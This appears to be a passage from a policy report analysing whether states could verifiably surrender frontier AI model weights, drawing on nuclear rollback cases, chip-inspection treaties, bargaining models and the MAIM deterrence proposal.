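A state that gave up 99.9 per cent of its chips and kept 1,000 could not serve millions of users or replace a large part of its workforce with AI. It would also struggle to build a better model, because a training run a hundred times larger than DeepSeek-R1's would take those chips more than 30 years.

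The state would still have the model, though, and some of the worst uses need very little computing. Harack and colleagues warn that even a small amount of use might be enough to help create a biological or cyber weapon. A government that wanted its model for that purpose could keep a few chips and lose little by giving up the rest. Similarly, South Africa would still have been a nuclear power if it had given up five of its six bombs and hidden the other.

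Chip inspections are therefore much better at showing that a state can no longer run AI at scale than at showing that it no longer has a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with thousands of chips working for months, and mostly leaves out small-scale use of a frontier model. The sensors it describes could miss such use because it would fall within their margin of error, and whistleblowers might miss it because so few people would need to know. In the data centre with 10,000 H100s, one copy of the model would occupy 0.24 per cent of the chips, so inspectors who could account for 95 per cent of the work might overlook 20 copies running day and night.

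The paper suggests that network taps and security features in the chips might be precise enough to monitor even small-scale use. But inspectors could fit or activate these only on chips they knew about.

### A draft agreement that leaves existing models in place

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, shows what a treaty based on chips might look like. The United States and China would run it together, and each could veto decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have a new international agency run the treaty instead.

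The draft would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It also covers every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Members would have 120 days to move these chips to declared sites, or declare the sites where they already were, and to submit a register with serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could write chips off and repair them in secret.

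At the declared sites, inspectors could check for forbidden training by using cameras, reading power use and rerunning computing jobs. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Members could also request an inspection of a suspicious place elsewhere. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But both the United States and China would have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not prove anything. In the companion text, a majority of a 15-member council could order the inspection.

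The draft does not require anyone to delete existing weights. By mid-2025, according to its commentary, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Many of these models' weights were public, so Scher and colleagues considered it unfeasible to stop people from using them. The draft only limits further training of these models, to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and lets owners keep running them at the watched sites. It is therefore a halt, similar to a nuclear freeze, rather than a rollback.

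Scher and colleagues allowed this because, they wrote in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They added that if a model could cause a catastrophe that way, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would need more intrusive inspections. Models have improved a great deal since then, so leaving existing ones in place is now a bigger risk.

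The draft's withdrawal terms are the closest it comes to a rollback. A departing state would give 12 months' notice and satisfy the others that it could no longer train or run systems above the agreement's limits. To do that, it would hand over or destroy all its covered chips and its equipment for making more. These terms are much tougher than the NPT's three months' notice, but they do not mention weights, so the state would keep its model files while losing the means to run them on a large scale.

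A state could also keep small groups of chips, because the draft agreement covers only groups more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, slightly too little for the smallest version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which takes up 1,400 gigabytes. But the H200, a later Nvidia chip, does arithmetic at the same speed and has 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H200s have 2,256 gigabytes, so a state could run Kimi on chips it would not have to declare.

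Scher and colleagues designed the limit to stop training, not to prevent this, so they based it on arithmetic speed. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They suggest that the limit might have to fall to eight chips. Eight H200s could not hold Kimi, but they could hold Mistral Large 4 if each of its trillion weights took up one byte. A much lower limit would start to cover equipment that small companies and university departments own.

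### Smuggled and rented chips

A state that had surrendered its chips could try to buy a few more in secret. Running one copy of Kimi takes 24 H100s, which fit in three servers and would cost about $750,000 at the 2025 price in the draft agreement (about $500,000 for 16). That is very little for a government. Even by the lower estimate of smuggling into China, smugglers have already delivered enough chips for more than 4,000 copies. Stricter controls could reduce that trade considerably without stopping a shipment this small.

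The state could also rent chips abroad, sending the weights to a foreign data centre and using the model over the internet. Inspectors could then search the whole country without finding an AI chip, so any rollback based on chips would need the cooperation of the countries that rent them out. The draft agreement allows outsiders to rent chips from its members, but inspectors would monitor those chips for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues say members could ban such rentals if monitoring were not enough.

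The United States has begun to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for such chips when they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres outside China to access Nvidia chips they could not import.

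The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would be a serious loss of scale, but Moonshot would still have the weights of every model it had already trained and could run them on whatever chips it had in China. A rental of three servers might also be too small to count as significant under the rule.

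### Would it be better to remove the chips than to watch them?

Watching a state's chips would alert other governments quickly but leave them very little time to respond, because a state that expelled the inspectors could load hidden model weights onto the chips within hours.

Removing the chips would cause a much longer delay. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for frontier AI. The delay would be shorter if only one state gave up its chips, because others could sell it new ones.

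Governments could also leave the chips where they are and make them depend on outside approval. Chips might stop working unless several governments regularly renewed a digital licence, or each side might have a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips. Governments could instead keep the chips in a third country, which could seize them if their owner broke the agreement. However, a rival could use the same controls to cripple a country's computers during a war. Existing chip security is also too weak to make such controls reliable.

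A state would lose far more by giving up its AI chips than Libya did by giving up centrifuges that had never produced anything, because the chips do useful work every day for companies, hospitals and public services. Harack and colleagues mention shutting down or destroying chips as a way to enforce limits, but do not examine it further because it would damage a country's AI industry. Most governments would probably accept inspectors at their data centres long before they agreed to remove the chips.

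Chip controls could become more effective over time. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so if inspectors tracked all new production, large hidden clusters would wear out or fall behind. Smugglers would also find fewer untracked chips to sell. But a state that wanted to run just one copy of an old model could do so for much longer by storing a few dozen unused chips.

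## What could be offered in exchange, and would the promises hold?

A state that gave up frontier AI would have to trust other states to keep rewarding it after it had lost the power to make them do so, and they would have to trust that it had not kept a copy of the AI. A larger reward can make up for some doubt on one side, but if both sides have serious doubts, there may be no offer that both would accept.

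### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when two sides would both like a deal, but one will later have reason to break it and nothing can prevent that. The political scientist James Fearon used this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why governments sometimes fight when a settlement would have left both better off. Even if each government understands the other's motives perfectly, it may still see that the other will gain by breaking its word.

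Of the cases Fearon discusses, bargaining over strategic territory is the closest to disarmament. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two sides fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Giving up a weapon poses the same problem, because the state that hands it over also loses the leverage that made others keep their promises.

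Fearon also worked out how large a shift in power has to be before it causes a war. Suppose that state A's chance of winning a war against state B is *p*<sub>1</sub> this year and will be *p*<sub>2</sub> from next year on. B values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's. War would cost B an amount *c*, measured in years' worth of everything in dispute. B does better to attack now if

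δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>

If the discount factor δ is 0.9 and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 58 per cent, B prefers to fight now unless war would harm it more than losing everything in dispute for 2.2 years. A state that disarms also loses relative power, but it can avoid this by refusing to disarm, which does it far less harm than a war. Commitment problems should therefore prevent disarmament more often than they cause wars.

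The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it. In such a race, a state that gave up its models while its rival kept developing would lose power immediately, and would lose more as the rival advanced.

### The price of a doubtful promise

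A simple model shows how doubt raises the price. Suppose a state values its AI capability at 10 a year, in any unit, and discounts the future by 0.9, so that next year's 10 is worth 9 today. Keeping the capability for good is then worth

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100

If the state were sure that payment would continue, 10 a year would buy the capability. Now suppose that each year's payment is followed by another with probability *q*, that payments never resume once they stop, and that the state cannot get its capability back. The lowest yearly payment it should accept is

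*P* = 100 × (1 − 0.9*q*)

With an 80 per cent chance of continuing each year, the price is 28. With a 50 per cent chance, it is 55.

The buyer, in turn, doubts whether the seller has kept a hidden copy. Suppose a real surrender is worth 40 a year to the buyer, and one with a hidden copy is worth nothing. If the buyer intends to keep paying and thinks there is an even chance of a hidden copy, it will pay at most 20 a year. A deal at 28 therefore fails, although two governments that trusted each other could have agreed on any price from 10 to 40.

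| Chance that payment continues each year | Lowest yearly price the state accepts | Greatest chance of a hidden copy at which the buyer still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 75% |
| 90% | 19 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 28 | 30% |
| 70% | 37 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 55 | No deal, even with perfect inspection |

Inspection can make some of these deals workable. If a search that had a 57 per cent chance of finding a hidden copy found nothing, the buyer's estimate of the chance that one exists would fall from 50 to 30 per cent, just low enough for the buyer to accept a price of 28. But inspection doesn't help a state that sees only an even chance of receiving next year's payment.

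Haggling can make matters worse, because accepting a low offer suggests that a state has kept a hidden copy. An honest state would refuse 20 a year, while a state with a hidden copy would accept it because it is giving up much less. A generous offer doesn't prove that the buyer is honest either, since a buyer that planned to stop after one payment could afford 55 more easily than an honest buyer could afford 28 every year.

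The buyer could pay the full 100 at once. In the model this works even if there is a 50% chance of a hidden copy, because the buyer expects benefits worth 200 in total. In practice the buyer would have nothing left to withhold if the state took the money and rebuilt. The buyer could instead deposit the money in a neutral country, which would release it in instalments. The state would know the money existed, and the buyer could still stop the payments if the state cheated. But somebody would have to decide whether the state had cheated, and no inspector could certify that the weights were gone. Protection from a future attack also cannot be delivered in advance.

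### What North Korea says about Libya

North Korean officials have described Libya's disarmament as a trap since NATO's first air strikes there. In March 2011 a foreign ministry spokesman called it "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", according to PRI (2011). That month, 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favoured a nuclear deal would now keep quiet.

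In 2018, shortly before Trump was due to meet Kim Jong Un, American officials including John Bolton proposed following the Libyan model. The BBC's *North Korea* has the full reply by Kim Kye-gwan, a North Korean deputy foreign minister. He objected to "abandoning nuclear weapons first, compensating afterwards", the order Libya had followed. He also called it absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with one that had been at an initial stage of development. Trump then made things worse by saying of Libya that "we decimated that country". The Arms Control Association's *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* explains that Trump was probably thinking of the 2011 intervention, whereas Bolton had meant the 2003 agreement.

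Kim Jong Un has since rejected most of what other states could offer in exchange for disarmament. In September 2025 he said there would never be negotiations about "trading anything with hostile countries in exchange for lifting sanctions", according to Manila Bulletin's *North Korean leader recalls good memories of Trump* (2025). In March 2026, weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, he also refused to disarm in exchange for economic benefits or security guarantees. South Korean analysts interpreted this as a comment on the war, according to KSL's *Kim Jong Un says North Korea's nuclear status is irreversible, threatens South*.

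These statements are weaker evidence than they look. As Fearon points out, a government has reason to exaggerate its resolve to get better terms, so North Korea might say its weapons were not for sale even if they were. However, North Korea has written its nuclear status into its constitution (OPB, *North Korea's Kim Jong Un ready to talk*, 2025), so a reversal would now be more embarrassing.

Gaddafi's fall also cannot explain why North Korea wanted the bomb, since North Korea had tested one five years earlier. The disarmament analyst Rebecca Johnson calls it "baseless" to conclude that disarming led to Gaddafi's death. She may well be right, but a buyer has to deal with what the other government believes. In the model, a leader who thinks promises will be kept only while the state has the weapon will put *q* at 50 per cent or lower, and ask for more than the surrender is worth.

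### Iran's uranium

Iran has been bargaining under attack, and over nuclear material rather than finished bombs. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed three of its main nuclear sites. According to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. The strikes damaged the plants but left inspectors unable to verify how much of this uranium, the material that mattered most, had survived or where it was.

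A wider war began on 28 February 2026, and on 17 June the two countries signed a memorandum to end it. Both promised not to start another war or threaten force, according to the text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Axios' *READ* (2026) reports that the memorandum also opened 60 days of nuclear talks, let Iran sell oil during them, and offered large economic incentives for a final agreement.

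At a minimum, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium inside the country under IAEA supervision. In return, the United States would end all its sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) quotes an American official describing sanctions relief as a "dial" that Washington would turn up as Iran's behaviour improved. A few days later, Vice-President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026).

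More fighting followed, and the talks stalled. By October it was unclear whether Washington still insisted that Iran end all enrichment, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). In November Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, said Iran would not send "a single atom" of enriched material abroad. Ten days later the foreign minister said Iran might accept a deal on its enriched uranium if the material stayed in the country, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026).

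On 4 December, Barak Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Iran and the United States had no direct talks planned. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade before they met, and American officials said they would not make concessions just to get a meeting.

Iran and the United States are each asking the other to move first. If Iran shipped its uranium abroad, it would lose its main bargaining asset at once, while Washington could restore sanctions at any time. Diluting the uranium at home is a compromise, because Iran would keep it but have to enrich it again before making a bomb. Iran signed a text that offered this, so even a state under attack may be willing to deal. But the promise not to use force, which Iran had most reason to want, did not hold. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that neither destroying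 Iran's facilities nor coercing its government has so far ended the programme.

### What could others offer for frontier AI?

No state has yet bargained over giving up its model weights. The most likely incentives are those used in the nuclear deals, plus some that depend on how companies supply AI.

| Inducement | What it would replace | How easily the giver could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions relief | Lost income | Quickly, by restoring the sanctions |
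| Security guarantee | Protection that the AI had provided | By doing nothing in a crisis |
| Chips for civil use | Computing for companies and public services | Only by stopping future deliveries |
| Access to models run by others | Use of frontier AI | Within minutes |
| Shared revenue | Profits from selling AI | At the next payment |
| Jointly held data centre | Use of frontier AI, with some control over it | Depends on who hosts it and holds the keys |

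All of these would compensate the state for giving up its AI, but none would show that it had deleted its last copy.

**Sanctions relief** suits a government that worries the other side will cheat, because it can restore the sanctions if it discovers that the other state kept a hidden copy of its AI. The state giving up its AI has reason to dislike relief that can be withdrawn. Relief also helps only a state that is under sanctions. For China, the nearest equivalent would be an end to American controls on AI chips, which would help it build more AI capability when the deal is meant to reduce it.

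**A security guarantee** would address the fear of attack or blackmail after the surrender. It is the hardest promise to believe because it has to be kept only after the state has become weaker, as Ukraine found. A promise from the rival that demanded the surrender would be worth least. A third country's guarantee would be better, provided that country could stand up to a rival that still had frontier AI. Stationing troops in advance could make the guarantee more believable, but troops would be little help against a cyberattack.

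**Chips for civil use** would let the state's companies and hospitals keep running less capable AI. They are also the inducement least exposed to a broken promise, since the giver cannot easily take back chips it has delivered. But the state could also use them to run a hidden model, so the giver would want to monitor them, which would make them less valuable to the state.

**Access to models run by others** would replace most civil uses of the state's own model, but the provider would keep the weights and could switch off access. Having several independent providers would reduce this risk. Suppose that three countries each offer full access, that each has an 80 per cent chance of continuing every year, and that a provider that stops never returns. If any one of them is enough, the value of access that the state should demand falls from 28 a year to about 18, which is below the 20 that the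 buyer was willing to pay. The calculation fails if the three would all stop together, for instance because they are allies or rely on chips that the same government controls.

**Shared revenue** would make up for lost profits and give the state a reason to want the agreement to last. There is some precedent in what Fearon calls "compensation" in the old European balance of power. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains of their own, and sometimes did, to give them less reason to attack it. A leading AI power might share its profits for the same reason. The other state could own shares in the AI companies instead of relying on yearly transfers, so that the host government would have to seize property to stop the payments. But governments sometimes freeze foreign assets, as the United States did with Libya's.

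**A jointly held data centre** comes closest to replacing possession of frontier AI. If the two governments split the keys, either one would lose its own access by withdrawing. That would be a strong deterrent if both relied on the centre, but a weak one if the richer partner had other frontier models at home. A partner that hosted the centre could also seize the building, so a neutral country would be a better site.

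### Can access replace possession?

None of the three nuclear rollbacks required a state to give up much that was useful to civilians. South Africa even kept its highly enriched uranium for civil use.

Uranium can be diluted until it is useful in a reactor but not in a bomb, and inspectors can measure the result. AI is different because the same weights may help a hospital, a software company and an army. A developer could give a state a weaker model for civil use, but this would leave the original intact, and inspectors would still have to find out whether the state had kept it.

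Access would preserve more of the civil value than this suggests. Perry World House argues that AI's military effects depend more on how organisations use it than on what any single model can do. The same is probably true of its effects in hospitals and companies. Much of what they have built up is trained staff, software and working habits, most of which they could keep if they switched to a model run by someone else.

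They would have to accept, however, that the provider could read their requests, refuse some, raise the price or change the model without asking. A hospital might accept this if its patients' data were protected. An intelligence service could not send its secrets to a rival's computers, and an army could not depend on a service that the enemy might switch off when war began. Access can therefore replace possession for much civil work, but not for the uses that worry other governments most.

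Cutting off supply can also backfire. Stumpf thinks the loss of American reactor fuel strengthened South Africa's case for a bomb. A state that lost access to foreign AI would have a similar reason to rebuild its own, and could do so more easily if it had kept a copy of its old system.

A state that gave up frontier AI could run an open-weight model on its own chips instead of relying on foreign providers. The model would be a few months behind the frontier, but nobody abroad could turn it off. This would make giving up frontier AI much easier for the state to accept, but less valuable to everyone else, because the state would still have most of the ability it had agreed to give up.

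### Weapons that states no longer need

The best inducement to give up a weapon may be its obsolescence, which nobody needs to offer. Williams (2026) argues in *Disarmament by Replacement* that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but "have almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". Williams distinguishes disarmament, a deliberate process, from obsolescence, in which a weapon loses its strategic value, usually because something else does the job better. Obsolescence often comes first and makes disarmament easier. Examples include crossbows, cavalry, zeppelins and dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships of the early twentieth century.

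Williams suggests that advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents or something invented by an AI system might one day take over some functions of nuclear weapons. This is partly a warning, because the replacements could be easier to use, less humane and harder for people to control, so a world without nuclear weapons might not be safer.

South Africa fits the argument well, since it decided to disarm after Cuba had agreed to leave Angola. Libya, whose programme was mainly useful as something to trade, fits fairly well. Ukraine is a harder case, because many of its politicians valued its warheads as bargaining chips even though Ukraine could not fire them.

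This argument risks being circular, because it is easy to say that any state that disarmed no longer needed the weapon. It is useful for prediction only if the loss of value can be seen beforehand, as the Cuban withdrawal could.

Model weights could meet Williams's test in several ways. Most commonly, a better model replaces them. Developers retire old models all the time. A state might willingly delete a three-year-old model in front of inspectors because it had a newer one, just as navies scrapped old battleships when they had better ships. Deleting the old weights would reduce the danger only if they could do something harmful, such as help someone make a biological weapon, that the newer model could not do or would refuse to do.

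Better defences might also make a model obsolete for a particular use, such as hacking. But the model could still write programs and analyse intelligence, whereas a zeppelin that could no longer survive over enemy cities had little military use left.

A state might also stop caring about having its own AI if access to other states' AI became reliable enough, or if the threat that made it want its own had gone. The second happened with nuclear weapons in South Africa. It seems unlikely with AI while governments expect AI to decide who is richer and stronger, since each new model adds to the value of having one. Frontier weights are currently close to the opposite of what Williams describes, because states value them highly and expect to value their successors more.

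### Limits that both sides accept

Two rivals could also agree to accept the same limit on AI in small steps, so that neither would have to disarm alone. This needs less trust than a deal in which one state gives up AI in exchange for promises, because neither rival becomes much weaker than the other at any point, and each can stop if the other does.

Fearon's theory supports this. In a footnote, he says that strategic territory should lead to war only if states cannot divide it finely, so that even the smallest possible transfer would abruptly change the military odds. If the parties can trade in small pieces, they can adjust the bargain as they go. Ukraine and Russia did something similar by exchanging warheads for reactor fuel on a monthly schedule.

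Small steps work only if cheating comes to light. Suppose a limit makes each side better off by *B* a year than having no agreement. A side that cheats gains an extra *G* a year until the other finds out after *k* years, and the agreement then ends. With a discount of 0.9, keeping the agreement is the better choice if

*G* ≤ *B* × 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ (1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>)

If the other side would notice within a year, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than nine times the yearly benefit of the agreement. If noticing would take five years, cheating only has to bring in more than 1.4 times that benefit. If the other side would never notice, any gain makes cheating worthwhile.

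Limits on chips are better suited to a step-by-step exchange than limits on weights. Two governments could each place 10 per cent of their chips under inspection, check the result and then move on to the next 10 per cent. If one cheated at any step, the other would lose little and monitoring would give it a fair chance of finding out. Weights cannot be given up gradually, because a state that has deleted nine of its ten copies still has the whole model, and inspectors may never find the remaining copy.

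Repetition also fails if one successful betrayal is decisive. Fearon compares this to two gunfighters who would both rather live in peace. Threatening to retaliate is useless because whoever is shot in the back can't carry out the threat. If a government believed that a few months' secret lead in AI could give a rival permanent dominance, it would treat even a small step as too risky.

Kim Jong Un has also rejected disarming in stages. In September 2025 he said that the United States and South Korea had destroyed the basis for talks by bringing up "phased denuclearization" (The Diplomat, *Kim Jong Un Says Denuclearization Is Off the Table for North Korea*, 2025). South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had proposed three stages, beginning with a freeze (Davenport, *North Korea Rejects Talks With South Korea, Seeks Them With U.S.*, 2025). But Lee kept full denuclearisation as the final goal,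 and a state that expects this to leave it defenceless has reason to refuse even a freeze.

A state may be more willing to accept limits on a technology if it won't later have to give that technology up. North Korea now wants talks on reducing arms instead of eliminating them, according to The News International's *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea’s nuclear status* (2026). The drawback for other governments is that by joining such talks they would be accepting North Korea as a nuclear power. An AI agreement that capped chips but let states keep their existing model weights would involve a similar concession.

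Mutual limits are also hard to agree. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House attributes this to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal, and doubts that a model built for two superpowers will work for three. It is more hopeful about agreements on military AI, arguing that the speed of AI progress is a smaller obstacle than people think because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. That is reasonable for armies, but a small team using a hidden model to design a weapon would not need years to reorganise.

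## What does diplomacy lose if AI capability cannot be surrendered?

Governments would lose the ability to certify that a state that once had frontier AI no longer has it, though they could still limit what that state builds next. The loss would do the most harm if it led a rival to attack a state before it built the AI, for fear that nobody could remove the capability afterwards.

### What rollback made possible

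Rollback let a state that had secretly armed rejoin the states that had not. South Africa entered the NPT as an ordinary non-nuclear member, and in 2010 the IAEA gave it the same finding as a country that had never built a bomb. No inspector could make such a finding about model weights, so a former AI power would stay under suspicion indefinitely. It might still return on other terms. In 2008 the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports agreed to let India buy civil nuclear technology, although India had tested bombs, stayed outside the NPT and kept its arsenal. In return, India put more of its civilian reactors under safeguards. Governments could similarly judge a state with hidden weights by the chips and conduct they could see.

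Sanctions are useful for bargaining only if they can end. The United States could lift its sanctions on Libya with some confidence because it had Libya's centrifuge parts in Tennessee. In April 1991 the Security Council told Iraq that it could export freely again once it had completed its disarmament. Iraq lost its nuclear programme within a few years but never convinced the Council that all its forbidden weapons were gone, and most of the sanctions lasted until after the 2003 invasion. A state that had deleted every copy of its model weights would face the same problem from the start, because it could not prove that none remained. Other governments could avoid this by tying sanctions relief to something inspectors can certify, such as the removal of 100,000 chips, and accepting some doubt about the weights.

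A freeze has sometimes been a first step towards dismantlement. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea shut down its plutonium plants and promised to dismantle them once an international consortium had built it two power reactors. The consortium never finished the reactors and the agreement collapsed, but plutonium production had stopped for eight years. An AI freeze could also stop new training for years, but it could not lead to verifiable dismantlement. That could make a freeze easier to negotiate with a government that refuses one because it expects disarmament to follow, as North Korea now does.

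Victors have also made disarmament a term of peace, as the Allies did with Germany in 1919. A victor could seize a defeated country's data centres, but even an occupying victor could not be sure of collecting the weights, because one person could carry them across the border. This matters less if the victor would not enforce the terms anyway. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to stop it.

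### Attack now, or wait?

Rollback also gives a frightened government a reason to wait, since it might later persuade its rival to give the weapon up. Suppose the government thinks its rival has a probability *p* of acquiring a dangerous capability, which would do harm *H*. Diplomacy would later reverse this with probability *r*. An attack would cost *K* and would stop the rival with probability *s*. Attacking is then the better choice if

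*s* × *p* × *H* × (1 − *r*) > *K*

The table assumes a 40 per cent chance that the rival succeeds, harm of 100 and an attack that costs 30.

| Chance that diplomacy later reverses it | Chance that an attack works | Expected harm that an attack prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 20 | Wait |
| 10% | 100% | 36 | Attack |
| 0% | 100% | 40 | Attack |
| 0% | 50% | 20 | Wait |

If diplomacy had an even chance of reversing the capability, the government in the example would wait, but it would attack if that chance disappeared. The nuclear record suggests a much lower chance. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and only South Africa has given them up, largely for its own reasons. If the chance were 10 per cent, the government would attack even though rollback was possible. Ruling out rollback would then change its decision only if its loss from an attack were between 36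 and 40.

This is a good argument that the loss is small, but it applies only to finished weapons. States have abandoned unfinished programmes far more often. The AI counterpart is an agreement not to train a model, which remains possible as long as others can monitor the state's chips. Diplomacy would lose the chance to persuade a state to give up a model it had already trained, whether in secret or before anyone objected.

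*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, considered three scenarios for preventive attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Irreversibility matters in both cases, because a state probably can't regain a monopoly once a second country has a working model. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the study's warning that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected AGI to leave them at their enemies' mercy and thought force could prevent this without a general war.

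Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that leaders would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss the danger as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either AI power might take a similar risk if the other's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Governments may also misjudge the balance of power, because AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two rivals could each believe that they would win.

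### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this temptation to attack into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

Under MAIM, each major power would spy on its rivals' AI projects and make clear which ones it would not tolerate. If a rival went ahead with one, the threatened state would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. The threat of this response should deter each state from trying to dominate the others.

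Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. This could give one country an overwhelming lead, or produce a system that nobody controls. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja explain that the threat is to pre-empt rather than retaliate, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is practical because frontier data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They hope MAIM will last some years, until states can adopt a system with better verification.

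If states can't give up the AI capability they already have, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to surrender model weights. Instead, states would threaten to sabotage rivals' work on models that don't exist yet. Critics doubt that states could tell when to act, that sabotage would work, and that the result would be stable.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, rejects the comparison with mutual assured destruction partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI research becomes more automated gradually. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that a state could take many small steps towards a recursion, none of which would seem to justify an attack, and that by the time the recursion was obvious, it might be too late to stop it. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability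 Problem* (2025) also argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM requires.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no country has taken down the American power grid. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because a recursion inside another country's buildings would be harder to notice than a blackout.

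Sabotage may also achieve too little. Abecassis points out that developers can restore the last good version of a model after an attack on its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

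Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is worthwhile, and that a country forced to harden its data centres has less to spend on research. This seems fair, but backups limit sabotage just as they prevent verified surrender, because an attacker is no more likely than an inspector to find the last copy. An attacker can prevent the next model by destroying chips, but the victim will probably keep the latest one it saved.

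The threatened state must also be able to avoid attack by complying. It can do this during a large training run by letting inspectors confirm that the data centre has stopped. But if the rival fears a model that already exists, the state could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it, so it has less reason to comply. MAIM therefore depends on states making their threats before training ends.

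Mazarr's main objection to MAIM is that it rewards the side that strikes in time, whereas mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms change what a state needs to build dangerous AI.

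Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments were spying on and hacking one another long before anyone proposed it. But MAIM would add another danger by discouraging states from protecting their data centres too well. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who favoured MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into AI projects and disrupt them. The same weakness would make the weights easier to steal, and nobody could recall the stolen copies.

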